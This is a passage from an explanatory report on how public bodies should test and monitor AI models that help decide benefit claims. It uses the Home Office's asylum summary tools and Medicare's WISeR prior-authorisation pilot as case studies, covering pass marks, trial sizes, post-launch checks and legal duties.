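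| **Agreement with the experts** | At least 85% | 88% | 86% | Pass |
| **Gap in false refusals between groups** | Under 10 points | 2 points | 7 points | Pass |
| **False refusals of terminally ill people** | No more than 1% | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 3% | Fail |
| **Flip rate on identical repeats** | Under 5% | 3% | 4% | Pass |
| **Refusals with sound reasons** | At least 90% | 95% | 91% | Pass |

The model agrees with the experts often enough to pass on that measure, but it fails the test because it wrongly refuses claims from four terminally ill people. The agreement rate could not have revealed this fault. If one claim in 50 comes from a terminally ill person, the random sample contains about 20 such claims, and the model could refuse them all and still agree with the experts on about 86% of claims.

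The office should also decide in advance what it will do if the model fails a test. It might send every claim from a terminally ill person to a reviewer and use the model for the rest. This works only if staff can recognise these claims before the model decides them. That is difficult when the prognosis appears only on page 30 of a hospital letter, so the office has to test the sorting too. If it changes the prompt instead, it needs 300 new claims for the next test.

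Tuckett (2026), the UK's independent borders inspector, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* on a pass mark for human caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims. At least 75% of decisions were supposed to get one of the top two quality scores. No core unit met the target, yet the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated the share as 54% and the Home Office as 62%, and they could not reconcile the two. The Home Office also planned to relabel two categories of unsatisfactory decision as "correct decisions with errors". The benefit office can avoid these problems by deciding, before it has any results, how to calculate the score, what counts as an error and what happens if the target is missed.

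### What old cases can't show

If the standing limit changes next April, the office should test the model before then on constructed claims whose right answers it knows, because past decisions can't show how the model applies the new limit. A new illness is harder to prepare for, since nobody yet knows what a typical file will look like. Until the office has enough claims involving the illness for a test, reviewers should decide them without the model.

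Applicants also adapt to the model. If advisers notice that the model tends to approve claims that give a figure for standing time, more claims will include one, whether or not anybody measured it. The archive can't show how well the model handles this, because past claimants had no reason to write for a model.

The largest gap concerns how reviewers will use the model's answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 re-reviewed claims, the reviewers were wrong on 168 and the model was wrong on 128. These totals both include 48 claims that the reviewers and the model both got wrong. If reviewers see the model's answers and make the final decision, the number of wrong decisions depends on what they do when they disagree with it.

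| What reviewers do when they disagree with the model | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| **Always keep their own answer** | 168 |
| **Always follow the model** | 128 |
| **Follow it only when it is right** | 48 |
| **Follow it only when it is wrong** | 248 |

The same model, with the same backtest score, could therefore remove most of the office's errors or add 80 more. Real reviewers will be somewhere between these extremes, and only a study of them can show where.

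### Silent run, trial and limited launch

In a silent run, the model decides new claims as they arrive, but the office hides the model's answers from the reviewers. Nobody knows the results yet, so leakage and memorisation can't raise the score. If the model agreed with experts on 88% of old claims but agrees on only 80% of new ones, the office should look for a leak in the old files or a change in the claims. The office also has to decide beforehand what to do when a hidden answer suggests that a reviewer has made a grave mistake. For example, a senior official who takes no other part in the test could check those claims.

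Reviewers never see the model's answers during a silent run, so the office needs a randomised trial to learn how they respond to them. A lottery decides which claims come with the model's answer, and experts who don't know which claims those were then judge the final decisions. The field trial of a bail tool used a similar lottery. If the same reviewers handle claims with and without the model's answer, they may carry habits from one kind to the other. Assigning whole teams by lottery reduces this problem but requires many teams.

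Trials also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 16.8% to 12.8%, the office needs about 1,230 claims with the model and 1,230 without. If two experts each spend 45 minutes on every file, the re-review takes nearly 3,700 hours. A study that takes less work can show whether reviewers notice errors. The office gives reviewers old files with model answers it knows are wrong and counts how often they overrule those answers.

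After a successful trial, the office can launch the model in one region or for one type of claim. It might let the model approve routine claims but send every possible refusal to a reviewer. This protects claimants from the model's false refusals, though the office still has to watch for false approvals. The office should write down in advance which results would make it stop using the model.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

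The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum casework, and neither decides claims. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches and summarises official information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

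The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots in 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases in a group that used the summary tool and 95 in a comparison group. Those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts. Quality checkers upheld a similar share of the decisions they sampled from each group, so the Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality.

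That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, mainly because specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what caseworkers do when given a bad summary.

The groups were also small, and the evaluation does not describe assigning caseworkers to them at random. Even if the checkers had examined all 429 logged cases, a gap of about 11 percentage points in quality could have been due to chance. The checks were also unreliable. Tuckett found that when senior caseworkers reviewed the quality checkers' work on decisions, only 38% of it was satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The figure was even lower the year before, which included both phases of the summary pilot. The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledges that the numbers were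 too small to test every group for bias.

The Home Office gave the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Its specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and Open Rights Group obtained the results. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the failure rates, and *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's definition of a failure.

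| | Pilot | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries checked** | All of them | 203 |
| **Failed** | 9% | 45 (22%) at the first check |
| **Failed a second check** | No second check reported | 30 of the 56 rechecked (15% of the 203) |
| **What counted as failing** | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

The rise from 9% to 22% does not prove that the tool got worse, because the definitions differ. After launch, specialists also scored whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail for a low score on that measure. Some summaries that the pilot would have removed for missing information may therefore have passed. Others may have failed for being unhelpful even though nothing in them was wrong.

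Open Rights Group emphasises that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, the 22% failure rate has a margin of error of about 6 points whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000, so the small share does not in itself make the rate unreliable. But the specialists could not protect the people whose summaries they never saw. If the sample is representative and the estimate of 70,000 is right, caseworkers received between 10,000 and 16,000 summaries that would have failed, depending on whether the first or the second check is more accurate.

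Before the October report, Norris answered questions from Parliament as the Home Office minister responsible. In *Asylum* (2026), he wrote that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. He pointed to regular quality checks on whether caseworkers considered every document, and to an inbox for reporting errors. In another answer, he wrote that the department planned further evaluations. Illingworth reports that the inbox received seven messages about summaries in four months. That count is a poor measure of how many summaries were wrong, since busy staff may not report the errors they notice.

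Reading the full transcript would be a strong safeguard, but caseworkers may not do it. The pilot did not measure how much of the transcript people read, and they have a reason to read less. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This goes too far, because a summary may also help them find their way through a transcript they still read in full.

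The Home Office could test this on old cases by giving caseworkers summaries that omit a decisive fact, such as an arrest, and counting how many of their decisions take the fact into account. Claimants can't make up for a missing check, because the Home Office does not tell them it uses AI on their claims and they never see the summary.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR is a pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed approval before Medicare pays for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) reports that doctors can also go ahead without requesting approval first and face a review afterwards. Six technology companies handle the requests, one in each state, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid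 Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But the companies earn a share of the savings, which CMS calculates from requests that lead to no paid claim, so they have an incentive to deny requests. The appeal rule only partly offsets this incentive. If a company wrongly denies 100 requests and 10 patients appeal and win, it loses its payment for those 10 but can keep it for the other 90. The clinician's review may catch some wrong denials first, though a clinician who sees the software's recommendation may defer to it.

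Letters from the first three months show that CMS had concerns about four of the six companies. In March it told Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, that healthcare providers had complained and that some decision letters were blank or had parts missing. It also questioned whether the company's pattern of denials fit the pilot's guidance. In February it told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

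In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published Neprash and Barnett's study of how the pilot affected the use of services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports the changes in use.

| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| **Spinal steroid injections** | −7% | +14% |
| **Other services in the pilot** | −22% | −4% |
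| **Services planned for the pilot but left out** | −2% | +5% |

The pilot probably caused most of the fall. If some wider change in the six states had reduced medical care, the services left out of the pilot should have fallen sharply too, and they did not. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* states that the study can't show whether patients needed the care they went without.

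A drop in the number of procedures doesn't show that the decisions were correct. Suppose doctors used to perform 1,000 procedures, 300 of them unnecessary, and now perform 800. The pilot may have prevented 200 unnecessary procedures or 200 that patients needed. A company could produce the same drop by denying one request in five without reading any of them.

Some patients may also give up before anyone decides their case. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for an injection. Under the new rules he had to make an extra trip, and when his clinic asked him to come in again to fill in a form, he didn't go. If he stops having injections, the count will fall even though no one has judged whether he needs them.

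The effect weakened in the second quarter. Doctors may have learned how to write successful requests, or patients may have received care that the early backlogs had delayed. CMS could find out whether the decisions were right by having independent doctors review random samples of denials and approvals again, without telling them what the company decided. It would also need to follow up patients whose doctors stopped submitting requests.

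### Checks after launch

An office that launches a model will look at claims where the reviewer overruled the model or somebody complained, but nothing draws attention to a mistake that the reviewer and model both make. The benefit office should therefore send experts a random sample of the claims on which reviewer and model agreed. If it samples 25 claims a week and 6% are wrong, the measured error rate will have a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points after a month and 1.3 after a year. The office would notice within a few months if the error rate doubled, but it could miss a smaller rise for most of a year.

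The organization should also track how often reviewers overrule the model. If the rate falls from 20% in the trial to 3% six months later, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking it. Random samples of claims where the reviewer agreed with the model can distinguish the two, because the error rate in those claims will rise if reviewers are accepting bad answers.

Appeals take little effort to monitor because claimants and tribunals do most of the checking. The office should record how many refusals are appealed and how many appeals succeed, separately for each group and each reason for refusal. A sudden run of successful appeals about phrases like "short periods" could reveal a consistent mistake. However, appeal results arrive months after the original decision, and the number of appeals can fall because claimants have lost hope or legal help. The results also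 have to reach people who can act on them. Tuckett found that the Home Office had no regular feedback from tribunal hearings on the quality of its original decisions.

The office has to retest whenever the developer changes the model or the office changes the prompt, the rules or the attachments. It can keep a set of claims and compare the old and new versions claim by claim. Suppose both versions agree with the experts on 880 of 1,000 claims, but the new one corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, all of which may affect terminally ill people. The office should apply every pass mark again at each retest. It should also replace some of the claims each year, because the rules change and repeated use makes the set a weaker test.

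### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people for public benefits, credit or asylum as high-risk, and requires their providers to test them for accuracy and examine their data for bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. An office in the EU therefore needs to check which date applies to its system.

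In the UK, the Ministry of Justice (2026) told Parliament in July that it requires tests of accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before it uses any AI tool, and monitoring afterwards. That policy covers one department, but older legal duties apply to public bodies generally. Under the Tameside duty, named after a 1970s court case, they must take reasonable steps to gather the information they need for a decision. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), by three barristers, argues that the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it fails to assess the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions. The opinion is lawyers' advice to a campaign group, and a court might disagree with it.

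The public sector equality duty, in force since April 2011, requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people who differ by race, sex or other protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that the police still had their own duty to check.
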